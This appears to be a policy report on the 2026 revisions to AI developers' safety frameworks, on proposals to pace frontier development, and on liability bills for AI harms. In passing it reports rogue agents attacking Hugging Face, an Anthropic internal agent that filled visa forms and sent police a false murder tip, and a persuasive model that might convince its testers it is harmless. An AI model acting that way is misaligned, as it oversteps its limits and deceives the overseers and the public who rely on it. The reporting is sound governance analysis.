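A tripwire is a threshold that forces a company to stop once a model crosses it. It works only if tests can show that the model has crossed it, and Anthropic says they often cannot. A Risk Report describes the level of risk, and no finding in it automatically stops work. Karnofsky argues that this will make it easier for staff to be honest.

His evidence is a report that Anthropic published in May 2025 on its ASL-3 safeguards. Writing it required staff to collect information from across the company and showed them where their case was weakest. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter or exempting a customer from it, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update, a pressure on everyday decisions that a tripwire doesn't create.

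Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report. He expects outsiders to compare the reports and embarrass companies with thin ones. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has found such reports revealing but cannot see how to write a requirement that xAI or Meta could not game. Publication, unlike a tripwire, also allows a company to disclose a serious danger and carry on.

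Outside review is supposed to close some of that gap, but version 3.0 requires it only at very high capability. Karnofsky explains that a reviewer would publicly judge evidence Anthropic could not publish in its own defence, and that the company had little experience of the process. Reviewers without conflicts of interest were also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them. He accepts that the threshold should ideally be lower.

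Anthropic has since gone further than the policy requires. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, on terms similar to an employee's. thezvi says the developers have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

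### From one company's promise to limits for all

If no company can safely stop alone, the remedy is for them to slow down together. Karnofsky accepted this in February, agreeing that "we can't leave this up to the companies". By the autumn, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for shared limits.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had established shared safety standards. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted him as evidence of a growing consensus.

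Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which made him fear that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI might go wrong, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

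His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) contrasts that step, which is credible because the company gives something up, with the other two, which also bind its competitors.

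On 30 November, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises its five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
2. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
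4. Companies would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period for itself. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law.

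OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, starting with their ability to reliably monitor the model. To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, the company will publish its own perplexity figures over time, and Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would "matter a lot".

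Amodei wants Congress to impose limits, while OpenAI's statement focuses on standards that developers would share. Such standards could conflict with competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American courts could treat an agreement to slow down as a conspiracy among rivals to restrict output, and that existing safe harbours offer only partial protection. Before these proposals, Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argued that fear of an antitrust case could deter companies from cooperation that plainly benefits the public.

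Other critics distrust the motive behind the plan. The American Conservative calls it a cartel whose rules only large, established companies could afford to follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, so he wants a law that also covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

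### Did Anthropic have to drop the promise?

The collective action argument is a good reason not to promise to stop regardless of what rivals do, but a much weaker reason to promise nothing. A company could commit to pausing if it could verify that its main rivals had also paused, and it would then lose no ground to careless competitors. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expects it would "slow down or temporarily pause" under those conditions, though it does not promise to.

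When METR proposed these policies in 2023, it suggested plain wording for the case in which rivals do not stop. A developer could continue if it had tried every other way to reduce the danger from its rivals, including pressing hard for regulation, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy always had some exception for rivals, and the exception was broad from October 2024. So by 2026 the old rule no longer clearly required Anthropic to stop alone in the situation the argument describes.

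Karnofsky argues against the suggestion that Anthropic should have kept the rule and used the exception when needed. He doubts that using it would have caused much alarm, because the evidence of danger would still have been ambiguous, and he thinks other developers would have learned only that a company can drop its commitments when they become inconvenient. He also thinks staff could not have worked towards the old requirements and the new Roadmap at the same time. His strongest objection applies to any conditional promise. A company cannot see its rivals' safeguards or unreleased models well enough to tie its own conduct to them, and such a promise might force it into a costly pause that nobody thought wise. Embedded evaluators at every company would weaken that objection.

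Karnofsky is less able to answer criticism of the original wording. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He says he always expected big revisions, and his earlier writing supports him. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compared such commitments to a minimum viable product, an early version that a company releases and then improves. But critics say that Anthropic staff repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what.

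By his own account, the lack of regulation had been known for some time by February 2026, and METR had described the problem of careless rivals in 2023. Those facts justified a promise that was openly conditional from the start. The case for removing the rule in 2026 therefore depends more on his evidence that it was distorting Anthropic's work.

### Would one company's pause change nothing?

Amodei's own strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", relies on one company's example changing what others do. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. In a recent example, Altman said within hours of Amodei's September commitment on evaluators that OpenAI would do the same. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up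 its lead.

There is little evidence on actual slowdowns. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cites the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic has briefly delayed its next model. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Two leading companies could therefore slow down for a while as at least one rival kept releasing models. But neither company's slowdown tests a pause lasting years, which Karnofsky feared ASL-4 would require.

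Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company could be the best way to raise the alarm in some circumstances, depending on the evidence and the politics. But he believed that a pause in February would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and would lose that credibility by dropping out.

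Some of those circumstances had changed by November. The Hugging Face attack had provided the kind of evidence that capability tests had not, and the White House had signed an accord with leading developers. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. According to thezvi, Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to recognise this if it were true.

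## The view that the revisions move risk from developers to everyone else

Critics of the revisions make two complaints. The first is that Anthropic broke a promise other people had relied on. The second is that when any developer gives up a precaution, the danger remains, and people who had no say in the decision bear it. Either complaint could be true of a company without the other, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

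### The broken promise

On 1 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 appeared, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz set out the case against Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He does not ask Anthropic to restore the pause rule, and he would rather it drop the rule openly than quietly just before a release. But he thinks a company that breaks a promise for good reasons has still broken it, and must accept that people will trust it less next time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and supplied much of the essay's evidence, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company to account.

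Most of the evidence concerns what Anthropic's staff told people. In an early online exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment from the policy's second page, and called such criticism lazy. In a comment under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Habryka wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. He had been pressing them about an older understanding that Anthropic would not advance the state of AI capabilities. They answered that, whatever vague things people had said about that, the policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it.

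Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, told Anthropic's staff that the company had used the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. He added that it had also used them to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than the talk of not pushing the frontier. He also said that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be.

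Karnofsky complains that he has seen few specifics about who relied on what, and he is partly right. Habryka's most concrete example is about the theft of model weights. People who wanted American companies to stay ahead of China told him that they did not fear Chinese theft, because Anthropic had committed to withstand it. He thinks some of them would have changed their plans if they had known that the target could not be met. He also estimates that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and money went into plans built on conditional promises, though others in the same discussion dispute that figure. The critics offer no comparable example of a business that bought Anthropic's models because of the pause rule.

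Lawmakers relied on the frameworks more directly. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that legislators in California and New York, and the drafters of the European code, had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. They required developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but let the companies decide what to put in them. A developer under such a rule can therefore reduce its legal duty by committing to less in its framework.

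Thomas says voluntary pledges were meant to show which rules worked before governments copied them. He thinks it was good that nobody had locked precise thresholds into law, since they turned out to be very hard to set years ahead. thezvi uses one of Karnofsky's own arguments against him, saying that if lawmakers find it easier to require what companies have already committed to, every abandoned commitment makes regulation harder. This slightly misstates Karnofsky, who was talking about practices that developers "already carry out", and Anthropic had never carried out the strictest safeguards that it stopped promising.

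### Was the promise ever unconditional?

Defenders mainly answer that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky complains that people treated a first draft as a "sacred cow", and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected that. He wants readers to judge each change on its merits and not presume that loosening a commitment is dishonourable. Hubinger says his comment was only about where the policy set its limits, and that he never claimed Anthropic could not change them.

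Habryka replied with an analogy. Suppose a user of his forum worries that the site might share private messages with third parties, and he answers that the privacy policy plainly commits the site never to do so. If he used a clause in the policy to amend it a week later and then shared the messages, he could hardly defend himself by saying that he had only been describing the text.

The wording of the old versions partly supports both sides. Anthropic wrote in its first policy that danger from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous, which reads like a rejection of the argument it later adopted. In version 2, it justified the exception for rivals on the ground that its own addition to the danger would be small. Thomas says the early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". Close readers had fair warning that the text might change,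 but people who asked Anthropic's staff what it meant often got a firmer answer, and Thomas's concession makes that hard to deny.

The dispute has since spread to the new policy. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic "is committed" to the reporting duties in version 3.0, Habryka objected that the honest word was "intending", because Karnofsky had just explained at length why nobody should treat the policy as binding. thezvi also concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and expects other developers to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety as a result. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The closest it has come is its decision to delay pre-training by about six weeks, which is probably too short to count.

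### From a dropped safeguard to somebody else's problem

The complaint about risk would stand even if Anthropic had never used the word "commitment". Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, says he would have predicted the companies' behaviour better by assuming that their people were "willing to impose huge externalities on others, without asking their consent". An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Put together from what the critics say, the argument runs as follows:

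1. A developer drops a safeguard, or stops tracking a risk.
2. The danger remains.
3. Somebody else now has to deal with it, whether by deploying the model more carefully, policing its effects or suffering the harm.
4. Those people cannot inspect the model, and the developer may not tell them what has changed.

When Anthropic revised its commitments in February 2026, outsiders lost a requirement that it stop if its models crossed the ASL-4 threshold before its security was ready. They did not lose a working defence, because Anthropic had not built the ASL-4 protections against state-backed thieves. Habryka says he told its staff for years that those protections were unachievable.

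OpenAI's April 2025 revision contains a clearer example. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework, according to Fortune (2025). If OpenAI stops running a test, businesses must run it themselves or do without it.

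Anthropic comes close to admitting that its own plans leave some of the danger in place. The gap between those plans and its recommendations for the whole industry roughly indicates the remaining risk. One commenter under Karnofsky's post asked whether readers should expect a disaster far worse than Covid-19 if a model crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons and companies did no more than Anthropic now plans. Another commenter defended the policy, saying its layout was meant to make such gaps explicit, including where a practice poses an unacceptably high risk.

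Karnofsky would add that if Anthropic had stopped alone, rivals would have created the same danger. The public is worse off than if every company had kept to the old rule, but perhaps no worse off than if only Anthropic had. "Transfer" is also a loose word for some of this, because a weaker safeguard can increase the danger to everybody, including the developer.

Different risks fall on different people. A deployer can restrict an agent's permissions or check its output, but it cannot stop thieves from copying the weights from the developer's servers. That risk falls on the public and on governments. Most frameworks never covered the smaller mishaps that deployers face. Deployers may still lose some protection when developers loosen the frameworks, because controls built to stop a model from causing a disaster can also catch smaller misbehaviour.

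Some developers present this responsibility as an advantage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports a panel's finding that four leading developers had weakened their pause commitments. In the article, the French company Mistral replied that businesses using its downloadable models can build in whatever safety controls they need. A large bank may want that freedom, but a firm with no machine learning staff can do much less with it.

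OpenAI made a small change of this kind in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It moved the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the root level, which only OpenAI sets, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. A user who overrides the rule then has to watch for any damage the model causes. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, but also reports the view that it makes no practical difference because users could already override the rule.

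### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is the best test of the argument, because the company said where the risk would go. The beta version of its framework gave each tracked risk a graded scale so that OpenAI could "get in front of escalating threats". Under that version, OpenAI could not sell a model that was still rated High on persuasion after safeguards. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked categories and did not make it a research category either.

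The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to stay on OpenAI's main list. OpenAI handles persuasion through three other measures.

| Measure | Who does the work | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | OpenAI, by shaping how the model replies | During each conversation |
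| Limits on political campaigning and lobbying | Customers, who must comply, and OpenAI, which enforces the limits | When a customer uses the model |
| Investigations of misuse | OpenAI | Usually once misuse has begun |

OpenAI kept much of the daily work, but none of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which it must hold a model back. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In practice, the work could fall to election officials, broadcasters and courts, at some cost to the state.

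In 2023 OpenAI defined a level of persuasive ability at which a model could talk almost anyone into almost anything, but its Preparedness Framework no longer has a threshold for that level. The argument for the change is that most harm from persuasion builds up slowly, so people can notice it and respond. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts this for present-day propaganda, which he thinks other teams should handle, but not for a model that persuasive. He argues that society could not easily respond to such a model, and that the harm could be irreversible because its victims would not want to reverse it. The model might also persuade its testers that it was harmless.

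Evidence from 2026 complicates the critics' view. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, even though OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any jailbreak, five months after Google DeepMind had added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework.

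The researchers measured whether a model would try, not whether it would succeed. They also chose extreme subjects, whereas an influence campaign can use ordinary political messages that few models would refuse to write. Still, the result suggests that rules for model behaviour can protect the public from some harms without a capability threshold.

Those rules, however, depend on how well OpenAI trains its models to follow them. When the company revised the Model Spec in October, it said its models did not yet fully reflect the new text, CNA reported. Because of regulation, the framework OpenAI wrote for California and the European Union again covers part of the persuasion risk, as harmful manipulation. Under the Preparedness Framework alone, though, OpenAI could release a strongly persuasive model before measuring how persuasive it was, and other people bear that risk.

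### What outsiders are not told

Businesses can budget for or guard against only the risks they know about. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, describes two cases from February 2026 in which customers would have struggled to learn about the risks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. In the introduction to its safety report, the company said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous, and that it required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to test that ability. A year earlier, it had moved the ability from its main list of risks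 to its research categories, and that change affected a safeguard for cybersecurity, which was still on the main list.

In the other case, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its tests of the older model still applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model. If she is right, customers used a frontier model for a week before Google announced it.

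Outsiders also learn about changes to the policies late or incompletely. Thomas says that from January 2025 Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0, thirteen months before the public saw it. thezvi warns in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's own list of changes was incomplete.

Developers have begun to answer this criticism. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This gives some outsiders a much better view, but a deployer still sees only what the assessors and OpenAI publish. Chris Painter of METR welcomed Anthropic's new risk reports but worried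 that, without a fixed threshold, danger could rise slowly and never produce a single moment that sets off an alarm, according to thezvi.

### What moves and what stays

None of these revisions changes who is legally liable. A developer's duty of care comes from the law, so if an agent wiped a company's records, the company could bring the same claims in March 2026 as in January. Editing a safety framework also doesn't change the developer's contracts with its customers, unless a contract refers to the framework. The developer still controls training and release, and is still exposed to accidents in its own laboratory.

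The revisions can raise the chance that harm reaches a deployer or a third party, and can shift the cost of precautions from developers to others. If a developer tests less or releases sooner, the logistics firm from the earlier example may need to restrict its agent further, pay for monitoring and have an employee approve risky actions. Those costs are immediate and certain, whereas compensation after an accident is slow and doubtful, particularly for a third party that cannot prove what went wrong.

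Lawsuits might also become harder to win. If courts treat published safety standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, a developer that lowers its own standard leaves plaintiffs with less evidence that it was negligent, although a court could regard lowering the standard as careless in itself.

The precautions also benefit the developer, because nobody will sue it over an accident that the logistics firm prevents. The firm has no ordinary way to charge the developer for the cost of the precautions.

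## The view that developers should pay for the harm their models cause

One way to charge developers for those precautions is to make them pay when harm occurs. The argument for this relies on an old principle in the economics of law that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. Legal scholars call this party the cheapest cost avoider, and it need not be the most blameworthy or the richest.

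### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Suppose a developer has 100 business customers, and each has a 1% chance this year of losing $10 million because of the model. Expected losses are then $100,000 per customer and $10 million in total. The developer can halve the risk for every customer by spending $1 million to retrain the model. A customer can halve its own risk by spending $40,000 on monitoring.

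| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Average losses that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Every customer | $4 million | $5 million | $9 million |
| The developer | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Developer and customers | $5 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |

If the developer does nothing, monitoring is worth buying, because it costs each customer $40,000 and prevents an average of $50,000 in losses. But the customers together spend four times what the developer would have spent. Once the developer has acted, monitoring saves each customer only $25,000, so it is no longer worth buying.

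The developer has a financial reason to retrain the model only if it bears enough of the loss. Retraining costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of average losses, so it saves the developer money only if the developer would otherwise owe more than a fifth of those losses. If its contracts cap its liability at $1 million per customer, it owes a tenth. Retraining would then reduce what it owes by only $500,000, so it does nothing, and the customers buy the more expensive protection.

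If the developer must pay for all the harm, it retrains the model. It may then raise its price by $60,000 per customer, with $10,000 covering the retraining and $50,000 covering expected compensation. Each customer still saves $30,000, because monitoring and the losses it failed to prevent would have cost them $90,000.

The 100 customers could in theory pay for the retraining at $10,000 each, but each would be tempted to leave it to the others, and none could easily check that the developer had done the work. A stranger whose server the model damages has no chance to bargain. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to do more to reduce AI risk, focuses on harm to such third parties and is less concerned with how AI companies serve their own customers.

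Negligence law should already hold the developer in this example liable. Under a test that American courts trace to Judge Learned Hand, it is careless not to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. But a court first has to learn that the retraining was possible and what it would have cost, and the developer may be the only party that knows. Under strict liability the developer pays whether or not it was careless, so it compares the costs itself. It also pays for the $5 million of losses that remain after the retraining, which the victims would bear under negligence.

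In practice, nobody knows the costs this precisely. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, bases its case on developers' control over a model's design. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues that "those best positioned to prevent harm face the least accountability". The argument is convincing when the harm comes from a defect in the model or an accident in the developer's laboratory, but much weaker when a firm using the model gives an agent administrator rights that the job does not need.

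Suppose each customer could also halve its remaining risk by spending $5,000 to restrict the agent's permissions. That would reduce its average losses by $25,000, but a customer sure of full compensation has little reason to do this. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share of it when their choices contribute to the harm.

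### Two model bills for the states

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills, drafts that any American state could adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability for disasters. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, also by Tsalidis, would cover ordinary harm too, but only when the AI model is defective.

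| | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | That a frontier model caused catastrophic harm | That a defective frontier model caused harm |
| Who can owe money | Frontier developers that helped build or release the model | Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause |
| Deployers | Exempt under this Act; other laws still apply | May owe the full amount, then recover shares from others |
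| Contracts | Waivers of victims' rights and indemnities for developers are void | Same |
| Records | No special rule | Developers must keep test results and logs for six years, or a court may infer the worst from their absence |

The ARCH Act applies to a company that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The definition of that harm has several alternatives:

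- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months.

These thresholds are far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Deaths and injuries can be counted from a single event or across all of one developer's models over a year, so many separate accidents could together legally count as a catastrophe. However, one bereaved family would struggle to find out about the other 99 deaths. Disruption of infrastructure has no minimum number of victims or financial loss, so an attack that shut down a city's water supply could qualify even if nobody died.

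The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. It would therefore override the courts' reluctance to apply strict liability once a dangerous object has left its maker's control, and it would also cover accidents during training. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

Deployers, cloud providers, resellers, toolmakers, end users and accredited universities are exempt unless they belong to the same corporate group as a developer of the model. The exemption covers only liability under this bill, so a careless deployer could still face a negligence claim. The clauses on exemptions and open-weight models use the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill does not define.

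Neither the wiped company in the earlier example nor Hugging Face would have had a claim under the ARCH Act, because their losses were too small. The product liability bill would help the wiped company more, but it would also expose the logistics firm to liability. If the model was defective and the firm's conduct was also a proximate cause, the wiped company could collect the whole sum from the firm, which would then have to recover the developer's share from the developer. Courts dividing the liability would consider each party's access to information about the model's risks, which should favour the firm.

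### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, a national product liability bill, on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, whether or not they come from a frontier developer. Hawley argued in a statement on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child, and that the same should apply to AI.

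Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a victim could sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or, under a form of strict liability, a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. The victim would still have to show that the claim was more likely true than not and prove proximate cause, according to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, though a court could infer a defect from some kinds of incident. A developer would have more protection if a deployer had made a major unauthorised change. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup.

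Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue under the bill, within four years. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that the bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which the firm says raises questions of fairness and due process. Covering past harm would compensate earlier victims but could not change how developers built the models that hurt them. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so a state could probably add its own rules.

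The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King signed on in March 2026, but the bill was still in committee in June, and no vote appears to have followed. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so another senator would then have to reintroduce it.

### Tracing the harm through human choices

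Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, starts from the decisions behind a harm. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he divides an AI system's life into five layers of human choice, which The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* summarises. Applied to the agent that wiped a stranger's server, they look like this:

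1. **Objective.** Did the developer reward the model for finishing tasks whatever it damaged on the way?
2. **Training and alignment.** Did the data and feedback teach it to stay within its permissions?
3. **Deployment.** What access and safeguards did the logistics firm give the agent?
4. **Use.** What did the employee ask it to do?
5. **Continuing care.** Did anyone monitor the agent and respond to earlier failures?

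At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. Foreseeability includes whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Harm can be foreseeable even if the developer did not predict the exact output, as long as it knew about that kind of failure. Hilbert also distinguishes users who deliberately defeat reasonable safeguards from those harmed in ordinary use.

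The method won't produce exact percentages of fault, and Hilbert does not claim that it will. He identifies four obstacles: long supply chains, hidden evidence, models that change after release, and courts that move much more slowly than the technology. For long supply chains, he looks to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one polluter can sometimes owe the full cost of a cleanup if nobody can separate the polluters' contributions.

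Hilbert's scheme only partly supports developer liability. The developer makes most of the choices in the first two layers and some in the fifth, but the scheme gives no reason to make the developer bear the whole loss when a deployer or user made the worse decision. The scheme is better suited to dividing a loss after an accident than to giving companies a clear warning beforehand.

### Support after the rogue-agent incidents

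Calls to hold developers responsible grew after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* (McCabe) describes "an unlikely coalition" behind the idea. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in State Department visa forms and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The agent never completed the forms and the police system flagged the tip as spam, but the governments did not learn of the incidents until months later, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026).

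At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley said the makers of a recklessly built agent should be responsible if it crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China instead, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported.

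Members of the coalition disagree about whether developers should pay for harm when they were not at fault. Hawley sums up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, which sounds like strict liability. But the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced a week later with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would make a developer liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A careful developer would owe nothing under that bill but would have to pay for all the harm under Ohm's proposal. The law that Amodei wants would also limit liability to carelessness.

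Strict liability would probably need a new statute. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

Congress may be more willing to pass a liability statute next year. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Her party won both chambers in November and is preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). But its 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and President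 Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, could veto a bill.

States may therefore move faster, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but they may not be free to do so. According to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a clause overriding state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a clause could block a state version of either model bill.

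### Proving which model did it

Even under strict liability, the victim must prove that the model caused the harm. The Institute's example of a catastrophe is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. The attacker might also have used textbooks, a skilled accomplice and a rival company's model. The ARCH Act does not relax the ordinary test of causation, so victims would have to connect the deaths to one developer's model.

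Tracing the incidents of 2026 depended heavily on the developers' own evidence. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that Hugging Face repelled the attack and that OpenAI later identified its own agents as responsible. Anthropic seems to have found its agent's visa forms only when it went back through its logs. A developer that expects to pay for every incident has less reason to search its logs or disclose what it finds.

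Advocates respond by proposing rules about evidence. The Institute's product liability bill would let a court draw conclusions against a developer that had not kept its records. Hilbert suggests presuming that a company was careless if foreseeable harm occurs, unless the company can show it took adequate care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes systematic safety documentation, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Lior argues that courts can often judge fault without looking inside the system, as when a driverless car runs a red light.

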